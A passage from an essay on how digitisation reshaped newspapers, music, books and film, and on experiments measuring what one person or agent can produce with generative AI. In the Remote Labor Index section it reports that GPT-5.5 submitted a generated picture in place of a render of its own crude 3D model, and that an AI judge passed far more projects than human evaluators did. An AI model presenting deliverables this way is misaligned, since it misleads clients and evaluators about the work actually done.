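| Editors | 2000 | 32,470 | 2023 | 14,670 | −55% |
| Reporters | 2000 | 39,800 | 2023 | 15,250 | −62% |
| Graphic designers | 2000 | 10,630 | 2023 | 3,810 | −64% |
| Advertising sales agents | 2000 | 33,480 | 2023 | 10,740 | −68% |
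| Printing press operators | 2000 | 16,060 | 2023 | 3,720 | −77% |
| Photographers | 2000 | 6,590 | 2023 | 1,220 | −81% |
| Desktop publishers | 2000 | 6,530 | 2023 | 640 | −90% |
| Prepress workers | 2000 | 13,890 | 2023 | 820 | −94% |
| Newspaper newsrooms | 2008 | 71,000 | 2020 | 31,000 | −57% |
| Digital-native newsrooms | 2008 | 7,400 | 2020 | 18,000 | +144% |

The Bureau changed its industry categories and some of its job titles between 2000 and 2023, so small differences between rows mean little. Its figures also leave out the self-employed, so a photographer who lost her job and went freelance is no longer counted.

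Newspapers lost most of their creative jobs as the web grew, and an even larger share of their other jobs. Arts, design and media occupations, which include reporters and editors, shrank by 62%, while all other occupations shrank by 83%. The creative share of the workforce therefore rose from 23% to 40%. These totals lend some support to the common belief that the web destroyed the non-creative jobs and spared the creative ones, but designers fared only slightly better than the people who sold advertising.

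Photographers lost a larger share of their jobs than press operators did. Digital cameras and then phones let reporters, freelancers and readers supply pictures that were good enough for much of the paper. In 2013 the *Chicago Sun-Times* laid off its entire photography staff and arranged iPhone photography training for its reporters. Photographers' creative skill did not protect their jobs once other employees could take acceptable pictures. An art director who replaces an illustrator with an image generator is making much the same substitution.

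Art directors kept most of their jobs, contrary to the forecast that people who direct others will lose theirs first. There were too few of them for the exact percentage to be reliable, but their pay is also evidence against that forecast. It averaged $47,900 in 2000 and $90,580 in 2023, a rise of 89%, while graphic designers' pay rose 40%, from $30,890 to $43,310. Consumer prices rose roughly 75% over the same period, so art directors' pay increased a little in real terms and designers' pay fell by about a fifth. Some of that gap may reflect which papers survived, since a large national paper is more likely than a small-town weekly to have an art director and to pay one well.

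Newspaper editors, the gatekeepers who chose and corrected reporters' work, also lost a slightly smaller share of their jobs than reporters did. Within the firm, jobs directing the work therefore held up better than jobs producing it. The forecast was much more accurate for newspapers as businesses standing between writers and readers, which lost their hold on the audience and four-fifths of their jobs.

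### What grew, and where

Between 2008 and 2020, American newspaper newsrooms lost 40,000 jobs, while newsrooms that began online added about 10,600. Local and national television newsrooms stayed about the same size, and radio newsrooms shrank. Total newsroom employment fell from about 114,000 to 85,000.

infoDOCKET's *Employment Trends in Newspaper, Periodical, and Book Publishing & Other Media* (2016) quotes official figures in which newspaper employment fell by about 275,000 between 1990 and 2016, while internet publishing and broadcasting gained 168,000 jobs. But the internet category also includes search engines, so its gains include engineering jobs, such as ranking web pages, that few laid-off reporters could have taken.

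Web design grew mostly outside newspapers. In 2023, newspapers employed 650 digital interface designers and 220 web developers, together about one for every eight graphic design jobs they had lost since 2000. Across the US economy, web developers and digital designers held more than 200,000 jobs by then. Shops, banks and hospitals needed websites, so designers willing to leave newspapers had many more employers to choose from than before.

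Search and social media work is harder to count because official statistics have no separate categories for them. A newspaper's social media editor may count as an editor, and someone who works on its Google rankings probably counts as a marketing specialist. Newspapers had 1,580 market researchers and marketing specialists in 2023, compared with 700 market researchers in 2000. The 2023 category is broader, but market research and marketing is one of the few kinds of newspaper work that may have grown. Even computer and mathematical jobs at newspapers fell by two-thirds.

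The new jobs often went to people other than those who had lost the old ones. Pew Research Center's *Decade-long decline in newsroom employment hit midcareer workers the hardest* describes cuts that fell unevenly by age between 2008 and 2018. A mid-career journalist with a mortgage and a specialism in county politics may need a salary that a start-up can't match. The start-up can hire a 24-year-old for less, and one who already edits video has fewer work habits to change.

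The new jobs also appeared in different places. About 22% of newsroom employees live in three metropolitan areas, compared with 13% of all American workers. Almost all digital news providers are in metropolitan areas, according to *The State of Local News 2025* (2025), an annual survey by Northwestern University's Medill journalism school, and they come nowhere near replacing the newspapers and jobs lost.

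Anna, a small town in southern Illinois, is one of the places they haven't reached. Paddock Publications closed more than a dozen papers in June 2026, including Anna's, according to Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026). A 130-mile stretch across that part of the state now has essentially no local journalism. Nationally, 238 counties have no local news source, 26 more than a year earlier.

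Nonprofit newsrooms as a group are growing. Members of the Institute for Nonprofit News took in more than $750 million in 2025, up 14% in a year, but the median newsroom's finances are close to leveling off (INN, 2026). Larger or new members must therefore account for most of the growth, and a founder who expects to match the sector's growth rate will probably be disappointed.

### Newsletters and the independent writer

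Writers of paid newsletters most closely resemble the independent creators in the AI forecast. One writer can publish worldwide without a press, delivery van or advertising department. Suppose she has 1,000 subscribers who each pay $60 a year. Substack, the best-known newsletter platform, keeps 10% and card fees take roughly another 3%, which leaves her about $52,000. The average newspaper reporter earned $53,700 in 2023 and could usually call on an editor and a lawyer. If one reader in twenty pays, she needs 20,000 readers to have 1,000 subscribers.

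Some writers earn far more than that. Substack said in November 2021 that it had passed a million paid subscriptions and that its top ten publications together took in more than $20 million a year. If the average subscription cost $80 a year, those ten collected about a quarter of all subscription revenue. Substack does not publish its writers' median income, but it is likely to be low, because anyone can start a newsletter for free and most people who do are unknown.

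Fame earned at an older institution helps a great deal. Bari Weiss had been an editor and columnist at *The New York Times* before she started a newsletter on Substack in 2021. It grew into *The Free Press*, a company with its own newsroom, which Paramount bought in 2025 for a reported $150 million. Her career supports the claim that an individual can now build a media business outside the old firms. It is weaker evidence that such a business stays small or independent once it succeeds, and unknown writers can learn little from it.

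### How far the comparison holds

The web and generative AI affect different costs. In 2000, 27% of newspaper employees worked in producing or transporting the printed paper, and an online-only publisher needed almost none of them. Generative AI can do some of the work of the 23% who wrote, edited, took photographs or designed. Desktop publishing is a closer precedent in this respect, because it also made the first copy cheaper to produce. With desktop publishing, designers and editors took over work that specialists had done, and total newspaper employment in 2000 was only 4% lower than in 1987.

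That precedent is less reassuring for creative workers today because they lack the protection that newspapers had then. Newcomers with page make-up software still needed a printing press and delivery vans, and local advertisers had few other places to go, so existing papers could keep much of the saving. Generative AI has arrived when distribution is already cheap. An illustrator's new competitors can reach her clients on the day they start, and competition may push her price down as fast as AI reduces her costs.

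The software also did not create the content. A page make-up program could arrange a story in columns, but a reporter still had to write it. Eric Heiman, a designer whom Walters interviewed, thinks AI is more significant than the Mac for this reason. He argues that eliminating the producer is a bigger change than altering how designers produce their work.

The loss of classifieds has no exact equivalent for an illustrator or a film-maker, whose income usually comes from the work itself. Musicians and book publishers also sold their work directly, and digitisation affected them differently from newspapers. But studios and freelancers also use some jobs to pay for others. A small agency may cover its rent by resizing banner ads while it prepares an ambitious pitch, and an illustrator may rely on routine commissions to support less profitable personal work. If AI takes the routine jobs, the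 work they paid for could disappear too, much as the loss of car ads led papers to cut political editors. Nobody has measured this for illustration as carefully as Djourelova and her colleagues did for newspapers.

Timing also complicates the comparison. Newspaper employment in 2000 was less than 2% below its level in 1995, the year Craigslist opened, so the web's effect on newspapers would have seemed negligible at that point. The largest one-year loss, about 44,000 jobs, came in 2009, during a recession that hit advertising hard. Image generators have been in wide use for about four years, so small changes in employment so far don't rule out large ones later. They don't make large ones likely either, because many technologies that had little effect in their first four years had little effect afterwards.

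Generative AI may reduce publishers' revenue as well as their production costs. When a chatbot answers a question, readers have less reason to visit the site that reported the answer, and the site has fewer visits to sell to advertisers. According to the Pew Research Center, *The Washington Post* eliminated around a third of its staff in early 2026, and its executive editor cited, among other causes, a steep fall in online traffic amid the rise of generative AI. Some employees and former leaders of the paper blamed the decisions of its owner, Jeff Bezos, so the cuts are not a reliable measure of AI's effect. But if search traffic keeps falling, publishers will face lower production costs and lost revenue at the same time, whereas newspapers previously experienced them about fifteen years apart.

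## Digital music, books and film before AI: more creators, new middlemen

Recorded music lost revenue and became cheaper to produce at about the same time. Napster, a free file-sharing service, appeared in 1999. US revenue from recordings fell from $23 billion that year to $7.4 billion in 2014, in 2021 dollars, according to *Platform Power Struggle* (Aguiar, Waldfogel and Zeijen, 2024). Most economists who study the slump blame unpaid copying for the bulk of it.

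An artist with a cheap microphone and a laptop could make a passable recording and pay about $10 to list it on iTunes. Waldfogel (2017) notes in *How Digitization Has Created a Golden Age of Music, Movies, Books* that an industry body put the cost of launching a new artist's album through a label at $1 million. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the $10 doesn't cover promotion. But the lower cost helps explain why musicians released more music even as revenue fell.

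### How many more works, and how good

The volunteer-run database MusicBrainz lists about 50,000 new songs for 1988 and almost 350,000 for 2007. Volunteers may have recorded recent music more thoroughly, but other counts show that output tripled between 2000 and 2010. American producers made about 500 feature films in 1990 and nearly 3,000 in 2010. Authors self-published about 85,000 titles in 2008 and almost 400,000 in 2012, after Amazon's Kindle let them sell e-books without a publisher.

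Waldfogel tested whether the extra works were any good by combining a few dozen critics' lists of the best albums into an index of how many acclaimed albums came out each year. The index stayed flat after Napster, even as revenue collapsed. Because each list has a limited number of places, the index can be used to compare years but not to tell whether every year got better.

He also looked at what people chose to hear. Radio stations play old songs less than new ones, so he compared songs at the same age. For instance, he checked whether stations played five-year-old songs from 2002 more than they had played five-year-old songs from 1999. Music released after Napster did better than music from the 1990s in both airplay data and four decades of gold and platinum sales awards. This measure covers a whole year's output, so it can rise when more songs are released, even if the average song is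 no better.

The number of film releases scoring at least 87 on the review site Rotten Tomatoes rose from under 40 in 1993 to 100 in 2012. Total production grew much faster, so these highly rated films became a smaller share of all films made.

Waldfogel then asked who had made the successes. If digitisation was responsible, more of them should be works that the old gatekeepers would probably have turned down.

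| | Outsiders | Earlier share of successes | Later share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | Independent labels | 12% of top-selling albums, 2000 | 35%, 2010 |
| Film | Independent studios | 20% of box-office and DVD revenue, 2000 | About 40%, 2012 |
| Books | Self-publishers | No bestsellers, 2007 | Over 10%, 2014 |
| Television | Channels other than HBO and the old broadcast networks | Under 10% of top-rated shows, 1970 | About 75%, 2010 |

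Only the row for books covers people working without a company behind them. An independent label is still a company that employs staff and turns artists away. *Breaking Bad* counts as an outsider in television because it appeared on the cable channel AMC, although Sony produced it. Self-publishers did best in romance, where they had over 40% of bestsellers by 2014. *Why the Digital Era Is a Boon for Pop Culture*, strategy+business' review of Waldfogel's book *Digital Renaissance*, mentions *The Martian* and *Still Alice* as novels that were first self-published.

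Waldfogel's later paper, *Digitization and Its Consequences for Creative-Industry Product and Labor Markets* (2022), estimates how much audiences gained from digitisation. He predicted each work's success from facts known in advance, such as budget, cast or the author's past sales, and assumed that only the most promising works would have come out without digitisation, including 250 films a year. The remaining works supplied about 10% of sales for film, 10% for bestselling books and half for television. These figures are rough because he used the number of ratings on the website IMDb as a stand-in for film and television sales, and had to assume how many bestsellers would have existed without digitisation.

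Success was more predictable for films than for books or television series. Facts known in advance explained 57% of the variation in films' success, compared with 21% for books and 11% for television series. A low-budget film with unknown actors is therefore probably less likely to succeed than an unknown writer's novel.

Waldfogel has doubts about how long the boom will last. He told the American Economic Association that some of the new books might come from a backlog of manuscripts that nobody would publish before, and that Netflix and Amazon might stop spending so freely once their competition was settled. He may have been right about television. The cable network FX's annual count of American scripted series fell from 599 in 2022 to 516 in 2023, though strikes also held up production that year.

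### What creators earned

More people earned money from creative work, but they earned less on average. US tax records show that the number of self-employed people in the arts, publishing, film and sound recording doubled from about half a million in 1997 to a million in 2016. Their total receipts, adjusted for inflation, rose from $16 billion to $24 billion, so average receipts fell from about $30,000 to $24,000.

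Waldfogel suspects the newcomers pulled average earnings down. In census surveys of actors, musicians, writers and photographers, earnings in the middle and at the top of each occupation held steady, while earnings at the bottom fell substantially. On this evidence, cheap digital tools drew in many people who earned very little without impoverishing the typical creative worker.

For musicians, the most detailed recent figures come from Spotify, the largest music streaming service. Music Business Worldwide's *80 artists generated $10M+ each from Spotify last year* (2026) gives the number of artists whose music passed each level of annual royalties:

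| Royalties generated on Spotify | Artists in 2017 | Artists in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Over $1,000 | 91,200 | 303,200 |
| Over $10,000 | 23,400 | 81,100 |
| Over $100,000 | 4,300 | 13,800 |
| Over $1 million | 460 | 1,540 |
| Over $10 million | 10 | 80 |

Some of this growth replaced income from CDs and downloads. The royalties include the shares of labels, distributors and music publishers, and Spotify doesn't know what artists take home. A four-piece band whose songs generate $10,000 receives at most $2,500 per member.

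About 13 million people have uploaded music to Spotify, and 81,100 of them (0.62%) reached $10,000. Spotify prefers to compare the 81,100 with about 250,000 "professional or aspiring" artists, which gives a success rate of over 30%. But Spotify arrived at the 250,000 partly by counting artists who already had 10,000 monthly listeners, so the comparison leaves out many people who tried and failed.

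Spotify supplies about 30% of the world's recorded-music revenue, and infers from this that an artist who generates $10,000 on its service probably generates around $30,000 from recordings overall. If so, only tens of thousands of acts worldwide generate enough for one person to live on in a rich country, even before anyone else takes a share. Britain's 2023 Musicians' Census, which drew nearly 6,000 responses, covered all work in music, including teaching and performing. Average income was £20,700, about what a full-time minimum-wage job paid, and 43% of respondents earned less than £14,000.

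Musicians also turned to touring. Waldfogel cites research by Mortimer, Nosko and Sorensen showing that digitisation increased concert ticket sales, at least for relatively obscure artists, whose free recordings presumably worked as advertisements. But the economist Alan Krueger calculated that the top 1% of performers took 60% of concert revenue in 2017, up from 26% in 1982.

Most authors earn little from books. The median American author made $2,000 from books in 2022 and $5,000 from all writing, according to an Authors Guild survey of 5,699 authors described in Publishers Weekly's *Author Incomes Post Small Gains* (2023). Full-time authors made a median of $10,000 from books and $20,000 when other writing-related work was included. In the guild's earlier surveys, median writing income fell from $10,500 in 2009 to $6,080 in 2017. The first of these drew mainly on guild members, so part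 of the fall may come from surveying different people.

Self-publishers who spend at least half their working time on writing and publishing do somewhat better than those medians might suggest. *Indie Authors' Earnings 2023* (Thomas, Battisti and Saenz De Juano Ribes, 2023) analysed 2,261 of them. The median author made $12,755 in 2022, less than the $15,080 that a full-time worker on the US federal minimum wage would earn in a year. The top 1% took 31% of the revenue.

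That median was almost 50% higher than the one Thomas and her colleagues had found for British authors in general. But they warn against comparing the two precisely, because the self-publishers came from many countries and answered a survey that circulated on social media and mailing lists. By contrast, Publishers Weekly's *New Guild Report Finds More Declines in Author Earnings* reported that self-published authors earned 58% less than traditionally published ones in the Authors Guild's survey for 2017. The guild also counted people who write occasionally, which probably explains much of the difference.

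More recent figures show little real progress. *The Truth About Self-Publishing in 2026* (Alliance of Independent Authors, 2026) reports a median of $13,500 in the organisation's 2025 survey. The Alliance, which represents self-publishers and helped commission the earlier study, calls this healthy growth. If the two samples are comparable, the median has risen about 6% since 2022, less than prices have.

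### Who lost, who adapted and who arrived

The fees and shares below are typical, and individual contracts vary.

| Intermediary | What happened | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Record shops | Most closed | About 30% of a CD's price |
| Video rental shops | Nearly all closed | Roughly half the rental fee, in deals that shared revenue with studios |
| Major record labels | Shrank, then recovered | Often 75–80% of a recording's income, out of which they pay for promotion |
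| Literary agents | Adapted | 15% of the author's income |
| Download and app stores | New | 30%, or 15% for many small app developers |
| Streaming services | New | About 30% of revenue at Spotify |
| Self-publishing platforms | New | 30% or 65% of an e-book's price at Amazon, depending on the price |
| Music distributors | New for most artists | About $25 a year at DistroKid; 9% of income at CD Baby |
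| Playlist editors | New | No fee for a place on an editor's list |

Shops lost the most because customers could download works without visiting a store. Tower Records closed its American stores in 2006, and Blockbuster, which had about 9,000 video shops in 2004, filed for bankruptcy in 2010. Netflix took over much of Blockbuster's role, but it usually pays a producer a fixed fee, so a surprise hit may bring its makers little extra money.

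Labels no longer needed to press discs and ship them to thousands of shops. American record companies, excluding music publishers and recording studios, cut their staff by about 36% between 2002 and 2017, judging by census figures that Waldfogel reports. But the major labels still owned the songs people wanted to hear, so every streaming service needed licences from them. In return, they obtained advance payments and ownership stakes in Spotify. Universal still held 3.5% of Spotify and Sony 2.9% by 2021 (Competition Policy International, 2021). US revenue from paid streaming rose from $0.8 billion in 2014 to $9.5 billion in 2021, which restored the labels to profit.

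Agents lost control over who could publish, but successful self-publishers still wanted someone to negotiate for them. Hugh Howey self-published his science-fiction series *Wool* in 2011. His agent, Kristin Nelson, then sold the American print rights to Simon & Schuster for a six-figure sum, while Howey kept the e-book rights.

He had good reason to keep them. An author who sells a $4.99 e-book through Amazon receives about $3.49, less a small delivery charge. If a publisher sells the same book for $12.99, the shop keeps about 30% and the author gets a quarter of the rest, which leaves about $1.93 after the agent's commission. The self-publisher earns more per copy at less than half the price, but she has to pay for her own editing and cover. If these cost $3,000, she needs to sell about 860 copies to break even.

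Amazon's terms can also change. Kirkus Reviews' *Beyond Harlequin* describes romance authors whose sales fell from thousands of dollars to hundreds. Such a drop was a serious danger for those whose contracts required them to sell only through Amazon. Some responded by selling through other shops too.

### The power of a playlist

Playlist editors do part of the job radio programmers used to do. Aguiar and colleagues followed 3,267 playlists of new music on Spotify from 2017 to early 2020. Spotify's own playlists had about 80% of the followers. To separate the effect of a playlist from the popularity of its songs, the researchers compared each song's streams just before and after it joined or left a large playlist. Every thousand extra followers brought a song about 6.6 extra streams a day.

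Spotify's largest playlist, Today's Top Hits, had 27 million followers at the end of 2020. If the average effect holds there, a place on it brings about 180,000 extra streams a day, worth roughly $500 to $900 in royalties. The editors who choose its songs have a good deal of power over musicians' income, though playlists of this kind accounted for only about 16% of the streams of top-200 songs in early 2020. Aguiar and colleagues didn't study Spotify's personalised recommendations, so the company's total influence is larger than what they measured.

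Spotify used this power to favour independent labels, whose music generally costs it less. The independents' share of promotion on new-music playlists rose from 38% to 55% in under three years. On American radio, by contrast, the major labels kept about 90% of the airplay for top-100 songs. A station that plays an unknown song risks losing every listener who dislikes it, whereas a Spotify user can skip the song and stay on Spotify.

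Few songs that entered the playlists became hits. Of the 409,335 independent songs, only 0.14% reached Spotify's daily top 200 within a year, compared with 2.09% of major-label songs.

Campaigners worry that Spotify will favour music that serves its own interests. Open Markets Institute's *Spotify Shifts Payments from Smaller Artists to Big Labels* (2026) points to the major labels' stakes in the company and to a programme that fills playlists with cheap music made for them. The playlist data don't support the fear of a bias towards the majors, at least up to 2020, but they fit the concern about cheap filler better, since cost seems to have guided Spotify's choices. Spotify also now offers Discovery Mode, which gives artists or labels a better chance of being recommended if they give up 30% of the recording royalties on the resulting streams. Economic theory predicts this kind of charge when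 works are plentiful and attention is scarce.

### Fewer middlemen, or larger ones?

A few large intermediaries replaced many small ones in selling and promoting music. In the United States, Spotify and Apple Music now do work that about 12,000 radio stations and 8,000 record shops once did. Many of the radio stations survive but matter less.

Choosing and financing music, by contrast, became less concentrated. The major labels made about 93% of American record sales in 1990, while the three remaining majors had about 67.5% of the world market in 2021. These figures cover different territories, but the growth of independent labels and self-releasing artists also suggests that the majors lost ground. Spotify (2026) attributes roughly half of the $11 billion it paid out in 2025 to independent artists and labels. Books changed in a similar way, as authors became able to sell their work without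 a publisher, though mostly through Amazon.

Digitisation therefore removed mainly the middlemen who could stop a work from coming out. Retailers still take about 30%, much as record shops did, and there are far fewer of them.

The old gatekeepers also took risks that the new intermediaries mostly avoid. A label that spent $1 million on an unknown singer lost the money if nobody bought the album. DistroKid collects its annual fee whether or not anyone listens, and Amazon pays nothing towards a novel before it sells. Creators now bear most of those early losses, and publishers can wait to see who succeeds. In the Alliance's survey, 20% of self-publishers with revenue under $50,000 had licensed work to a traditional publisher, compared with 90% of those at $500,000. Tom Weldon of Penguin Random House has called self-publishing "a sort of feeder system".

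## Experiments: what one person with AI can produce

Online shops let novelists publish without a publisher, but novelists still had to write their own books and usually paid someone else to design the covers. Generative AI may let one person do more of these jobs. To test this, researchers randomly give some people access to AI and compare their work with the work of people without it.

### One person with AI against two without

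The best-known experiment, described in *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025), took place at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble between May and July 2024. The researchers had 791 employees work alone or in pairs, with or without a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each pair combined one person from research and development with one from the commercial side, as the company's own product teams do.

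Participants spent a day on a real problem from their own division, such as baby care or grooming. They came up with five ideas for a product, its packaging or its marketing, picked one and developed it into a written proposal. Experts in business and technology scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them or whether the writers had used AI.

| | Proposals | Average quality, compared with one person without AI | Share in the top tenth |
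|---|---|---|---|
| One person, no AI | 154 | – | 5.8% |
| Pair, no AI | 115 | +6.3% | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 155 | +9.6% | 7.7% |
| Pair with AI | 126 | +10.2% | 15.0% |

One person with AI did about as well as two without it; the gap between 9.6% and 6.3% is within the margin of error. AI more than doubled the length of the proposals, but the experts probably weren't just rewarding length, since longer proposals scored no higher among people who worked without AI.

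A second person added almost nothing to the average once AI was available. But pairs with AI reached the top tenth about twice as often as individuals with AI. That difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. If the difference is real, a studio looking for one outstanding idea might still want two people.

AI improved the ideas more than it helped people choose between them. Pairs without AI picked the best of their own five ideas about half the time, compared with roughly 37% for participants with AI and 20% for guessing. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that chatbots tend to agree with their users, whereas a human teammate objects. This partly supports Woodbridge and O'Hare's view that taste will keep its value.

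A product proposal resembles the early part of creative work, such as an art director's decision to use a 1930s-style seascape or a screenwriter's outline for a film. The participants at Procter & Gamble didn't have to draw the packaging or make the product, and in film or animation, turning the idea into finished work costs most of the money. The pairs were also mostly strangers who met online for a day. One person with AI might find it harder to match an art director and an illustrator who have worked together for years.

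### Making ads with an AI partner

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) tested something closer to commercial art. They recruited 2,234 Americans online and gave them 40 minutes to make as many good ads as they could for a think tank's annual report. Some worked with another person and others with an AI agent, which could chat, write and edit text, choose pictures and generate new ones. Ju and Aral didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI, but nearly everyone with an AI partner guessed correctly.

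People with an AI partner made 50% more ads each than people with a human partner. Human pairs still made more in total, nearly eight ads compared with about six for one person with AI. The AI agent therefore replaced much, but not all, of the second person's output. Nobody in the experiment worked alone, so it is unclear how much of the per-person difference came from the AI helping and how much from human partners slowing each other down.

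Independent raters scored the human-AI teams' text about 0.3 points higher than the human-human teams' text on a seven-point scale, and their images about 0.1 points lower. Both kinds of team could choose from the same seven stock pictures or generate images with DALL-E 3. Neither drew its own pictures, so the difference in images came from how the teams chose and requested them. Two people discussing a picture seem to have been slightly better art directors than one person working with a chatbot.

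Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where users saw them 4.9 million times and clicked 7,546 times. Ads from the two kinds of team performed about equally well. Ads with better text got slightly more clicks, but the human-AI teams' advantage in text was too small to make a measurable difference overall. The participants made these ads in October 2024 with tools that are now obsolete, so the weakness in images may have disappeared.

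### Newer studies of design, video and illustration

The design-software company Figma tested its own AI tool, Figma Make, on 50 designers and 50 product managers, who plan digital products but usually leave the design to others. Everyone attempted the same three changes to a social media app (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026, *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*). Half of each group could use Figma Make, which edits a design in response to written instructions.

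On the tasks people completed, the tool cut total time by about 35% for product managers and about 17% for designers, though the designers' saving was no longer statistically significant in a second analysis. The hardest task was making a comment panel open when the user clicked an icon. Access to the tool raised the share of product managers who could do it by 38 percentage points.

All participants had a picture of the finished design to copy. In effect, someone had already done the art direction, and the experiment tested whether a non-designer could carry it out. The result supports the idea that a marketing manager could produce a banner ad without a production worker, but provides little evidence about whether she would know what to ask for.

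In *Decoupling of Usefulness and Novelty* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), novice designers made some ads with generative AI and some without. Experts found the AI-assisted ads stranger and more creative, but no more attractive, useful or suited to the brand. A client who only wants an acceptable ad might see no improvement.

Video experiments are still very small. In *Creative Intent as an Evolving Shared State* (2026), 30 people each used two AI systems, with half an hour on each to make at least 15 seconds of video. At 15 seconds per half hour, the footage for a 90-minute film would take 180 hours, not counting the time to check that the shots fit together. The study compared two ways of using AI, so it can't show whether one person with AI can match a crew.

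Professionals may respond to AI by putting in less effort. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) found in *Better Technology, Worse Motivation* that AI gave professional illustrators quick early improvements but made further work on a picture less worthwhile. Many chose to save time and accept a worse final result. That could be sensible for a routine commission, where the client won't pay for the last improvements, but it is more of a problem for independents who hope to match a studio's finish.

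### Better stories that are more alike

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) is the standard reference on whether AI makes creative work more alike. In its experiment, 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults. Some could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, others could ask for up to five, and the rest had no AI. Each idea was only a three-sentence premise, and people wrote the stories themselves.

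Another 600 people rated the stories. Access to five ideas raised novelty scores by 8.1% and usefulness scores by 9.0%. Usefulness meant how well a story suited its readers and whether it could grow into a publishable book.

Before writing, participants took a short creativity test in which they listed ten words as different in meaning as possible. Low scorers gained most from the AI ideas, and their stories caught up with those of high scorers, who gained almost nothing. The participants were ordinary people recruited online, so the high scorers were not necessarily skilled writers.

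Doshi and Hauser measured similarity by converting each story into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Each writer with access to AI benefited from it, but their stories were closer to their group's average, which gave readers less variety to choose from. The shift toward the average was about a tenth of the range among stories written without AI.

Later studies mostly also found that AI made ideas less diverse. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) combined six results covering 1,017 participants and estimated that AI reduced the diversity of ideas by about 0.86 standard deviations, a large effect. Without one extreme result, the estimate fell to 0.66. In Ju and Aral's experiment, the text of ads from human-AI teams was also more alike, especially when people left more of the writing to the AI.

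Switching to another model may not add much variety, because different models also produce similar work, according to research cited in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026). *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reports that giving the AI a variety of personas reduced the similarity but required more computing. At Procter & Gamble, the gap in quality between each participant's best and worst ideas stayed about the same with AI, but this doesn't rule out sameness, because ideas can vary in quality and still resemble one another.

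Similarity between works weakens Aguiar and Waldfogel's argument that releasing more works produces more unexpected hits. A thousand similar stories offer fewer chances of such a hit than a thousand different ones, and they compete more directly for the same readers.

### Whether experts keep their lead

Experts usually still produce better work with AI, but their lead can be small. Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues (2025), in *Expertise elevates AI usage*, gave image generators to professional artists and untrained people. The artists were better at both copying a picture and producing something different from it, but the untrained people were "only a small step behind". An AI model that attempted similar tasks by itself did about as well as people, though it didn't surpass the best of them.

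*Artly* (2026) similarly reports that, in the wider research, novices often gain more from AI, while experts' skills often still give them better results. The Procter & Gamble study is a partial exception, because employees who regularly developed new products gained at least as much from AI as those who rarely did. The less experienced group did hardly any better in pairs than alone, so AI helped them more than a colleague did.

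Slightly better work may still earn much more, as in Rosen's theory of superstars. But a client who needs a rail poster or a menu may accept the second-best picture if it is cheaper. The same experimental result could therefore be good news for a well-known artist and bad news for an illustrator who depends on routine commissions.

### AI agents attempting whole freelance projects

In most of the experiments above, a person stayed in charge. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) instead tested how often AI agents can complete paid freelance work without human help. The index contains 240 real projects in 23 fields, including graphic design, animation and game development. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work (Epoch AI, *Remote Labor Index*) and were worth $144,000 in total (The Decoder, *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*),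 an average of about 25 hours and $600 each.

In one project, the AI agent must make a 60-second animated ad for a tree-care company from only a recorded voice-over. It has to decide what to show, draw it, animate it and match it to the words. Human evaluators then compare the result with the version a paid professional delivered. The agent passes if its work is at least as good, a standard meant to reflect what a paying client would accept.

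The first scores below come from United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype*, and the later ones from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

| AI agent or model | Results published | Projects passed | Approximate number out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | October 2025 | 1.7% | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | 2.1% | 5 |
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
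| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |

The top score rose sixfold in less than a year. Part of the increase may come from a better set-up, since the newer agents could use more than 30 professional programs and had up to 24 hours per project. Developers have released stronger models since July, so the best agents today would probably score higher.

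The newer set-up also included a second AI agent that criticised the first one's work and sent it back for changes, much as an art director does with a sketch. The Center for AI Safety found that this improved the results. But when it tried an AI judge for the final scoring, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a render of its crude 3D model. An evaluator had to open the model to notice this.

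An agent that usually fails can also be expensive. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project. If it had spent the full amount each time, each success would have cost about $950, compared with an average of $600 for the professional's work. Most projects probably cost less than the limit, but a client would also have to pay someone to check which projects had succeeded.

Projects that took people longer were no harder for the agents. Some digital art that would take a person hours could take them minutes, but they could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game. An independent game developer might therefore get the art quickly and still have to test the game herself.

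The index probably understates what one person can do with AI, because a freelancer could fix an agent's mistakes instead of rejecting the whole project. But Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, note that such tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. A high score would not show that an agent could handle changing requests from a client like the railway's marketing manager, who asked for a bigger train after seeing the finished poster.

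### Clicks, income and longer projects

Experiments on how audiences respond to AI-made ads have produced conflicting results. A summary from NYU Stern reports that ads made entirely with AI drew up to 19% more clicks than ads by human experts, while using AI to modify human-made ads brought no significant gain. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) likewise describes a carefully designed AI system that beat both human designers and an AI model built only to make attractive pictures. But Peruta (2026), in *Research: AI-Generated Ads Perform Worse Than Human-Made Ones*, found that AI ads did worse among 3,000 American consumers, even though they couldn't tell which ads were made by AI.

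Some of the disagreement may come from how the ads were made and whether they looked artificial. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich and two American universities analysed more than 16 billion ad views and found that AI ads did best when people took them for human work. This was not a randomised experiment, so advertisers whose AI ads passed for human work may also have been better at advertising in general.

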